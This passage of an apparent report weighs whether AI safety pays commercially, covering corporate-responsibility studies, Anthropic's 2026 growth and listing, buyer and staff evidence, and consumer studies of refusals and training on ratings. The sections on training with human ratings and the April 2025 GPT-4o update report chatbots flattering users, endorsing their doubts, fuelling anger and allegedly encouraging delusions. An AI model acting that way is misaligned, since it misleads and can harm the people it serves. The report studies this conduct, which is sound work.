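A reader could find problems in the original paper without new data. It compared the two groups on six measures of performance but reported significance tests for only two, both of share returns. King calculated that one of those two results could not be right. The authors told the journal that the word "not" was missing and that the sentence should have called the difference not significant. That left one significant result out of six. If sustainability had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result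 being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

*Erratum to "The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance"* (2025) corrects the sentence. In September 2025 the authors also acknowledged that the paper misdescribes its matching method. King reports in Trellis' *A landmark sustainability study was wrong. Correcting it took two years* that they said the description belonged to an exploratory study they had cut for length, and that they had left it in by accident. King disputes this explanation and thinks the error makes the results impossible to interpret. His article also misstates the paper's claim as outperformance of roughly 40% a year, many times the gap the paper reports.

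The dispute was still open in 2026. *JOMSR volume 4 issue 1 now published* (Martin, 2026) announced a journal issue containing a commentary on the replication by Eccles and his co-authors and a reply by King. *False claims in a published no corrections no consequences* (2026), a blog post from March, quotes King's account of his complaints to the universities. He said London Business School found no violation by Ioannou because he had not carried out the analysis, and Harvard would not disclose whether it had reviewed the matter. The journal had not corrected the description of the method and was in the early stages of reviewing a comment by King. In July, Poets&Quants' *Why Harvard Business School Keeps Producing Research Scandals* (2026) counted the Serafeim case among the school's troubles and suggested that the school's practice of combining scholarship with advocacy might be partly to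 blame.

King has also challenged an influential 2014 paper, which reported that responsible companies find it easier to raise money. This matters here because a lower cost of capital is one possible gain from safety investment. King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, calls the finding unsound because the paper's method cannot support it. King has done much of the checking in this field, and few of the other well-known results have been checked as closely.

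### Two market crashes

An unexpected crisis offers another way to separate cause from effect, because companies cannot have chosen their earlier conduct in response to it. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2017) uses responsibility ratings from before the 2008–2009 financial crisis to compare how companies did during it. Shares in highly rated companies returned four to seven percentage points more during the crisis than shares in low-rated ones. The highly rated companies also had higher profits and sales per employee, and borrowed more. Lins and his co-authors think these companies had earned trust through years of decent conduct, and that this trust became valuable when people lost faith in business generally.

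The crash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 provided a second test, with conflicting results. In *Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks* (2020), Rui Albuquerque and colleagues found that American companies with high environmental and social ratings again had higher and less volatile returns. In *ESG Did Not Immunize Stocks During the COVID-19 Crisis, But Investments in Intangible Assets Did* (2021), Elizabeth Demers and colleagues found that a high ESG rating no longer predicted better returns once they accounted for intangible assets, such as software, brands and the results of research.

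Their result repeats the lesson about R&D from twenty years earlier. An unexpected crash rules out reverse causality, but companies still enter it with different amounts of cash, debt and research. A reputation for honesty may also have been worth less in 2020, because that crash began with a virus, whereas the 2008 crisis began with a loss of trust in banks. That would fit the conditional view, although two crashes are too few to test it. For AI companies, an accident that made customers doubt the whole industry would be a closer parallel to 2008.

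### Surveys of "responsible AI"

Consulting firms have begun to report similar links for AI. In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives, EY found that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI systems were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth. EY advises companies on responsible AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Every source of endogeneity applies to such a survey. Growing companies have bigger budgets for monitoring. Companies with skilled engineers are likely to have both better monitoring and more profitable uses of AI. If an AI system makes money, a company is more likely to keep it and therefore to monitor it. The same executive typically describes both the company's precautions and its results, and in the wider research on CSR this kind of self-report produced the largest correlations.

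These surveys cover companies that use AI. A study of the companies that build frontier models would have better records but far too few companies. With six developers, the correlation between safety spending and profit would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. A researcher would need about 1,600 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07, the average in the largest set of pooled correlations. Accounting for other differences between companies makes the problem worse, because a model that predicts the profits of six companies from their safety spending and four other characteristics will normally fit perfectly, even if safety has no effect. Ten years of data on the same six companies would help only a little, because a company's results in one year closely resemble its results in the next.

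### What would settle it

For companies that use AI, an experiment is possible. A government or insurer could offer free safety audits and support to a random half of several thousand companies and compare the profits of the two halves a few years later. Some companies would decline the offer, and some of those without one would pay for an audit themselves, so the researcher would have to scale up the difference:

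effect of an audit = (difference in profit between the halves) / (difference in the share of companies audited)

Suppose 60% of the companies in one half and 10% in the other had an audit, a difference of 0.5, and average return on assets differed by one percentage point. The effect of an audit would then be 1 / 0.5, or two points. The experiment would have to be large because profits vary so much. If returns have a standard deviation of 8 points, it would need about 2,000 companies for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, and about 8,000 for a one-point effect.

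A frontier developer could run a different experiment, randomly assigning its customers to stricter or looser safeguards and comparing how many renew their contracts. This would measure the safeguards' direct effect on sales. It would miss any gain in reputation, because customers in both groups would think equally well of the company. Field experiments on shoppers and jobseekers come closer to measuring reputation, though mostly outside AI.

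Delays are the hardest to study because no company will postpone a major model at random. But if a regulator had to test every frontier model before release, it could randomize the testing order, which would make the length of each wait partly random. A few dozen releases might be enough to reveal a large cost. The comparison could overstate that cost, because a delayed company's customers may go to the rival it is being compared with. If the delayed company loses $100 million of profit and the rival gains it, their results differ by $200 million, twice what the delay cost the first company.

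## Do business customers and staff reward safer AI companies?

Anthropic is the strongest example for the argument that safety pays. It has presented itself as the careful AI developer since its founders left OpenAI, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times its revenue a year earlier. That growth supports the argument only if customers chose Anthropic because they thought it was safer.

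### Anthropic's growth and listing

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. An amendment a week later reported third-quarter revenue of almost $17.0 billion, slightly above a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion. The recent quarters in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The earlier figures come from Fortune (2026) and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 are totals for longer periods minus the known quarters.

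| Quarter | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

Large customers supply most of this revenue. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. They accounted for 74% of sales and spent about $2.2 million each on average. Buyers of that size have the resources to test a model and question its maker before they sign, so they should be the best placed to reward safety.

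Some of Anthropic's customers clearly weren't paying for caution. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue ($1.7–2.3 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's November listing, above the $70 to $78 the company had estimated two days earlier in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale raised $93.5 billion, the most of any listing on record, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The shares fell about 10% on their second day, when other technology shares were also falling. At that price, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the past year.

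Anthropic's listing is weak evidence on whether a reputation for safety makes capital cheaper. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this obligation could lead some investors to value the shares less, particularly after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The sale still set a record, but nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched without any such discount.

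### Anthropic's own explanation

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that its safety positioning "may" attract businesses, and that a lapse would therefore hurt it disproportionately. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a risk can appear there even if no one has measured it. If the passage is right, Anthropic's reputation works as collateral, as in Klein and Leffler's model.

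Anthropic also gives investors reasons for its success other than safety. It describes Claude as built to follow written rules on safety and honesty, but it also says its newest model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it attributed its growth to being "the intelligence platform of choice for enterprises and developers".

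Anthropic's sales pitch makes it hard to separate safety from capability as reasons to buy. CIO Dive reported that Dario Amodei told an audience of business and government buyers he saw no conflict between making models "safe, secure, reliable" and having the best model. A bank that picks Claude because it makes fewer mistakes, for example, is rewarding both safety and capability.

### Coding, an early start and the cloud

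Most outside observers credit Anthropic's growth to how well its models write software. Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 respondents and found that the share of businesses using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. It attributed much of the rise to coding assistants, according to SaaStr. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* also credits demand for coding, along with interest in the company's Mythos model, which finds security flaws in software.

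The most detailed survey of buyers comes from the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed senior executives at 100 large companies. Executives who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were running its most advanced models, whereas many of OpenAI's were still using older ones that worked well enough. Wang, Kahl and Xu don't give safety as a reason for the shift towards Anthropic.

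*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) reached much the same conclusion, summing up the market as "money follows capability". Menlo has the opposite interest, because it owns part of Anthropic and might be expected to play up anything that sets the company apart from its rivals. It estimated that Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models rose from 40% to 55% in a year.

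Trust mattered to the executives in the a16z survey, but it did not always favour the company best known for safety. About 65% preferred to buy AI applications from established suppliers when they could, citing trust as well as easier integration and purchasing. This preference mainly helped Microsoft. Some executives who said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI mentioned greater trust in the models' accuracy, which supports the view that reliability pays off commercially.

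The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that capability drove it. The company had a reputation for safety for years before its sales took off, and because that reputation hardly changed, it cannot by itself explain the sudden acceleration. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In November it released Opus 4.5, which was much better at long tasks, and Menlo reports that traffic from AI agents on one large platform tripled the following week. Anthropic's quarterly growth then jumped from 48% to 132%. Safety could still have contributed if companies began to care more about it once they let AI act without supervision, but neither survey tested this.

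Another explanation, from Axios, is that Anthropic led largely because it focused on business customers early. This could explain why the company was well placed when coding agents became useful. Distribution also helped, since businesses can buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many already have contracts. But distribution can't fully explain Anthropic's lead, because Google sells its own models through its own cloud, and Menlo estimates that Google's share of business spending fell from 21% to 9%.

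This evidence doesn't rule out a modest commercial benefit from safety. If 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who would otherwise have gone to a less cautious rival, its reputation for safety brought in about $1.7 billion. A survey of 100 executives could easily miss a 5% effect because its margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

### When a rival's model improved

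What customers do after a rival releases a better model is more informative than the reasons they give. A buyer who chose Anthropic for its caution has less reason to leave when OpenAI's models get smarter. In September 2026, many buyers moved at least some of their spending. Weekly spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 on OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to the models they choose. OpenAI's new Astra model also overtook Anthropic's Fable in data from Ramp, which handles company cards and bill payments. Both findings appear in Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

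Fewer companies abandoned Anthropic altogether. In Ramp's broader index, 43.8% of American businesses on its platform were paying Anthropic in August, compared with 39.8% for OpenAI. The two measures can differ because a company may keep a subscription to one supplier while sending most of its work to another. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families. Neither OpenRouter nor Ramp covers many of the largest companies, which often buy through negotiated contracts or a cloud service.

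Replacing an AI model can take weeks of work, so a customer may stay with Anthropic out of convenience, and loyalty is poor evidence of a preference for safety. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year, and 70% of those needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. Some of the replacements may have been newer models from the same supplier. By contrast, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) concludes from Ramp's figures that businesses switch easily according to performance, price and restrictions on data.

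A buyer that switches may still value safety. For example, a company that values Anthropic's caution at $50,000 a year will switch if a rival's better model would save it $80,000. The movements in September therefore suggest that many buyers valued Anthropic's reputation less than the advantage of a better model.

Some buyers move their spending for reasons unrelated to safety. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Price matters too. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

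Anthropic's slower third quarter fits this pattern. Revenue grew by 47%, about a third of the previous quarter's rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, blames several unpopular Claude releases, strong competition from Astra and the data-retention terms attached to Fable. He also mentions claims that business is seasonally slow in those months. Price cuts explain some of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

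The whole market may also have been cooling. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that business spending on AI through Ramp rose by only 1.65% in October. Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter is even weaker evidence about demand, because the company attributed it mainly to expensive short-term computing and matching its employees' donations.

The complaint about data retention shows that buyers and the public can want different things from AI safety. Stored records can protect outsiders by helping a supplier detect misuse, but to a finance department they are confidential information that could leak. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) reports that retention terms can matter more to companies than a model's test scores, so buyers do pay attention to risk, but mainly to their own.

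### Safety grades and growth

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, where a panel of experts grades developers on their safety practices. The table compares developers' overall scores in the December 2025 edition, where an A is worth 4, with two measures of growth among business customers.

| Company | Safety grade | Share of business spending, 2025 to 2026 (Menlo) | Change in share of businesses using it, year to March 2026 (SaaStr) |
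|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 40% to 55% | +128% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 27% to 31% | −8% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | 21% to 9% | +48% |

By Menlo's measure, the three companies rank in the same order for growth as for safety. But three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so the orders would match by chance one time in six. By the other measure, the orders differ because Google grew while OpenAI shrank.

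The evidence from companies with lower grades is mixed. Elon Musk's xAI received a D and had hardly any business users, which fits the idea that safety pays. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also received a D, yet Menlo found that open-source models, which include DeepSeek's, rose from 11% to 19% of business usage. Their share of spending stayed at 4% because they are so cheap.

Even a perfect correlation between safety investment and growth across more companies would not show that safety work causes growth, since growth can also fund safety work. Moreover, Anthropic became the standard example after it succeeded, and if it had failed, people might now cite it as proof that caution loses customers.

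### Can responsibility attract better staff?

A reputation for safety might also make hiring easier, and researchers have tested this kind of effect in experiments, though outside AI. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business and advertised jobs in American cities. They sent a randomly chosen job description to each person who enquired, and some descriptions mentioned the firm's charitable work. They report that mentioning it raised the number of applicants by about 25%, roughly as much as raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour. The people it attracted also worked faster and more accurately.

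It is unclear how far this result applies to AI researchers, who choose between a handful of employers and can earn millions of dollars. Hiring one exceptional researcher may be worth far more to an AI company than the wages a company saves when a few more people apply for a data-entry job. But that researcher may also care more about computing power, colleagues or shares.

Corporate responsibility can also make staff behave worse. List and Fatemeh Momeni hired about 3,000 people online for a short job and told some of them that the employer would give to charity. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), they found that the donations raised the number of workers who shirked by about 20%. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad.

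The parallel with AI is imperfect because the charity was unrelated to the job, whereas safety is part of the work at an AI company. Still, employees who are confident that they work for the responsible company might question its decisions less, and an employer that measured only the number of applicants would miss that problem.

### Hiring and resignations at AI companies

Anthropic attracts and keeps staff better than OpenAI, according to the available figures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment records, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. It put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI. However, the rate at Google DeepMind was 78%, so a company can keep its staff without making safety central to its image.

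Money has since become a strong rival explanation for why staff join and stay. Sacra reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Anyone who joined between those dates and was granted shares may have become rich, whatever they thought about safety. People who stay may be waiting until they can sell their shares.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 shows that a reputation for safety can both attract people and drive them away. He had joined earlier that year because of that reputation. The State of AI cites his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. As he left, he warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one of his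 colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

Soon afterwards, by early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

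These departures are evidence that some specialists care enough about safety to give up a valuable job, but they don't show how many do. A company with 5,000 employees and 10% annual turnover would lose about 40 people a month, nearly all without publicity. To learn whether safety affects turnover, researchers would need to compare how many people leave companies with different safety records, why they leave and where they go.

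Coxon's case gives some support to the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. A company that recruits people by promising caution is likely to employ more people who will leave, and criticize it in public, if they think it has broken the promise. The threat of losing them gives managers a reason to be careful, but it can also be a disadvantage of having advertised safety.

### How to find out

The simplest way to test whether customers reward safety would be to choose at random which of them see safety information. A service such as OpenRouter could show half its customers an independent safety grade beside each model's price and show the other half only the price. If the first group spent more on the highly graded models, the grades must have caused the difference. The test would need about 10,000 customers in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 52% in the share who choose the safer of two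 models.

Large companies negotiate their contracts, so researchers could instead ask their purchasing managers to choose repeatedly between hypothetical models that differ in price, ability and safety grade. The choices reveal how much the managers would pay for a better grade:

value of one more grade = β_s / β_p

- β_s (beta-s) measures how much a model's appeal rises when its safety grade improves by one step.
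- β_p (beta-p) measures how much its appeal falls when its price rises by one dollar.

If β_s were 0.2 and β_p were 0.1, managers would pay an extra $2 per million output tokens for each one-step improvement in a company's safety grade. That would be a 10% premium on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which costs $20 per million output tokens. People often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually spend when using their company's money, so researchers would have to check the answers against real purchases. They should also grade how well a company protects its customers separately from how well it protects outsiders.

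To test the effect on staff, an AI company could copy the experiment by Hedblom and his co-authors, varying both the pay and the description of its safety work in its first message to possible recruits. It could estimate from the replies how much pay a good reputation can replace. It would then need to follow the people it hired for several years, recording how well they worked, whether they raised concerns and how many left after it delayed a model or released one early.

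## Do consumers reward safety or engagement?

Most people who use a chatbot at home don't test models on their own work or negotiate contracts, as business buyers can. Many pay nothing, and they judge the product largely by how their conversations go. A consumer company therefore has a strong reason to invest in engagement, meaning whatever keeps people using the product. This investment makes chatbots safer in some cases and less safe in others.

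### Training on human ratings

Safety and sales coincided most clearly in a training method that came out of alignment research. Early large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could continue a piece of text but were bad at following instructions, and they often made things up. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this with the help of about 40 contractors:

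1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The team trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person will prefer:

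probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73%.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data made similar choices. When the request contained all the information needed for the task, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

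The final round of training for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and his co-authors concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment work was a better investment at the time than a larger model. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, launched later in 2022. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A free and simple chat window also contributed to its success, but few people would have kept using a chatbot that ignored their instructions.

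This kind of safety sells because users notice the benefit as soon as they use the model. The same training did much less to protect people other than the user. InstructGPT's developers prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm during training, and the model usually complied with harmful requests. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a business customer might want a model that maximizes the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

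### The flattering GPT-4o update

Training a model on ratings reinforces whatever raters like, including flattery. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the formula above, flattery then adds 0.2 points of reward, so training will tend to make the model more flattering.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 530 people from 52 countries, who talked to four models without knowing which was which. Participants rated the models trained on people's earlier ratings four to six points higher, out of 100, than the standard version. Those models were also more sycophantic, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Each point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the added sycophancy accounted for about one point of the increase. The models' more specific answers accounted for more of it, about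 two points.

OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

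Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on the company's standard tests, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

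Early signs of trouble appeared before that update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, traced them to March, when people began writing to OpenAI's leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model but lost the argument, according to the investigation as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In 2026, Florida and eight other US states sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

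In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers evidently thought the safer version was reducing engagement, but competition could also explain the problem, since Turley said that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever.

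Users' behaviour is more mixed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that the company brought the old model back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then the company had given its newer models more warmth and a choice of tones, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

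Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put GPT-4o's remaining users at about 100,000. Some protested, and others tried to recreate the model on their own computers. The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, the great majority moved to the newer models, though some may have just accepted the default. A company can apparently make a popular chatbot less flattering without losing most of its users, but it may upset some of its most devoted customers.

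### What happens when a chatbot refuses

Refusals are a more direct test because the user doesn't get what they asked for. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request and choose the better of two models' answers or declare a tie.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
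|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a note about the model's limitations | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal because the model lacks information or ability | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Visitors preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. Answers with an ethical warning did as well as ordinary ones, so visitors seem to mind not getting an answer much more than being warned. They were more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

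The penalty for each refusal was large, but refusals were rare. If every ethical refusal had won as often as an ordinary answer, the average win rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. For a model that refused one request in ten, the increase would be almost three points. These figures may not apply to paying customers. Many people visit Chatbot Arena to test models, perhaps by trying to provoke them, and subscribers who prefer another model's answer may still keep their subscriptions.

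Companies can also make their chatbots' refusals less annoying. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people to evaluate chatbots' replies to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information while leaving out the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The reactions barely depended on whether the person asking meant harm. Training a model only on such ratings would therefore teach it to refuse politely without teaching it when a refusal protects someone.

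Even reliability can be unpopular if it means fewer answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot gave 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and statements that it was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to no answer, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. When the chatbot sometimes declined to answer, they did not consider its other answers any more accurate. People who had to act on the answers might have judged differently, but the result suggests that consumers reward a company for making its chatbot right more often and may punish it for making the chatbot say when it can't answer.

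Strict companies may also lose some requests to competitors. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same website, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Applying the same refusal policy to every model could shift market share back to the proprietary models, because being strict would no longer put them at a disadvantage on these requests.

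### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, whose main product lets users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited those users to two hours a day. It also introduced a system for checking ages (Fortune, 2025).

The ban followed pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's characters had harmed children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, but did not disclose the terms. Customers had not asked for the ban, and Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that teenagers were unhappy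 about losing the chats.

The ban probably put little revenue at risk. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, roughly 10% of them under 18, and was on track for about $50 million in annual revenue, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. If minors brought in as much per person as adults, they accounted for about $5 million of that. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts recurring revenue at only $30 million, which would lower the minors' portion to $3 million. Minors may also be less likely to pay for the $10 monthly subscription, and ending their chats saves computing costs. But some adults may leave because they dislike age checks.

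On these figures, the ban would pay for itself if it prevented $5 million a year in legal costs. If half of the company's revenue came from minors, the ban would have to prevent $25 million a year. Lawsuits can therefore make restrictions profitable even when customers oppose them, but the lawsuits have to be more expensive when the restricted customers bring in more of the revenue.

There are no good public figures for usage or revenue after the ban. Dataconomy (2025) reported that use by minors had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures, but the company's chief executive linked the decline to the games and video the app had added. Profit would also be hard to interpret, because an improvement in January 2026 halved the company's computing cost per token.

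### What people will pay

The best evidence on whether shoppers pay for ethical products comes from real shops. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in American supermarkets and compared sales with those under a neutral label. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular coffees by almost 10%. Sales of the more expensive one held steady when its price rose by 8%, but a 9% price increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30% and revenue from it by about 24%.

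In an earlier experiment in clothing outlets, Hainmueller and Hiscox found that a label about fair working conditions raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% but did nothing for a cheaper one. These experiments are encouraging for the case that safety pays, because some shoppers were evidently willing to pay to protect farmers and factory workers they would never meet. But the shoppers had a simple label to go by, usually with a similar unlabeled product on the same shelf, and AI has no equally familiar label.

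Most experiments on what people would pay for safer AI concern privacy, which protects the user. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of AI training. Human review can help a company catch misuse, as can the stored records that some business customers object to.

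More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance partly explains this gap. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on their conversations, and those who did know took more precautions.

Greater trust did not lead to a larger market share either. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it. In either case, Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to have reached relatively few of the people who don't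 use its products.

Other studies also find some willingness to pay:

- In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, users on average overpaid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Real labels can rarely offer such a guarantee.
- *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee. Trust had no clear link to how much they would pay.
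- The participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment made hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. They offered 43 cents more for the model trained on their own earlier ratings than for the standard version, although the training had also made it more flattering.

None of these studies shows what consumers would pay for a safeguard that protects only other people.

### An experiment with three groups

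A chatbot company could learn much more by assigning new subscribers at random to three versions of its product. One group would get the ordinary version. Another would get a version with an added safeguard, such as less flattery, but would not be told about it. The remaining group would get the same safer version with a label from an independent tester. The company would then compare how many people in each group were still paying after a year, as in this invented example:

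| Version | Still paying after a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% |
| Safer, without a label | 58% |
| Safer, with a label | 61% |

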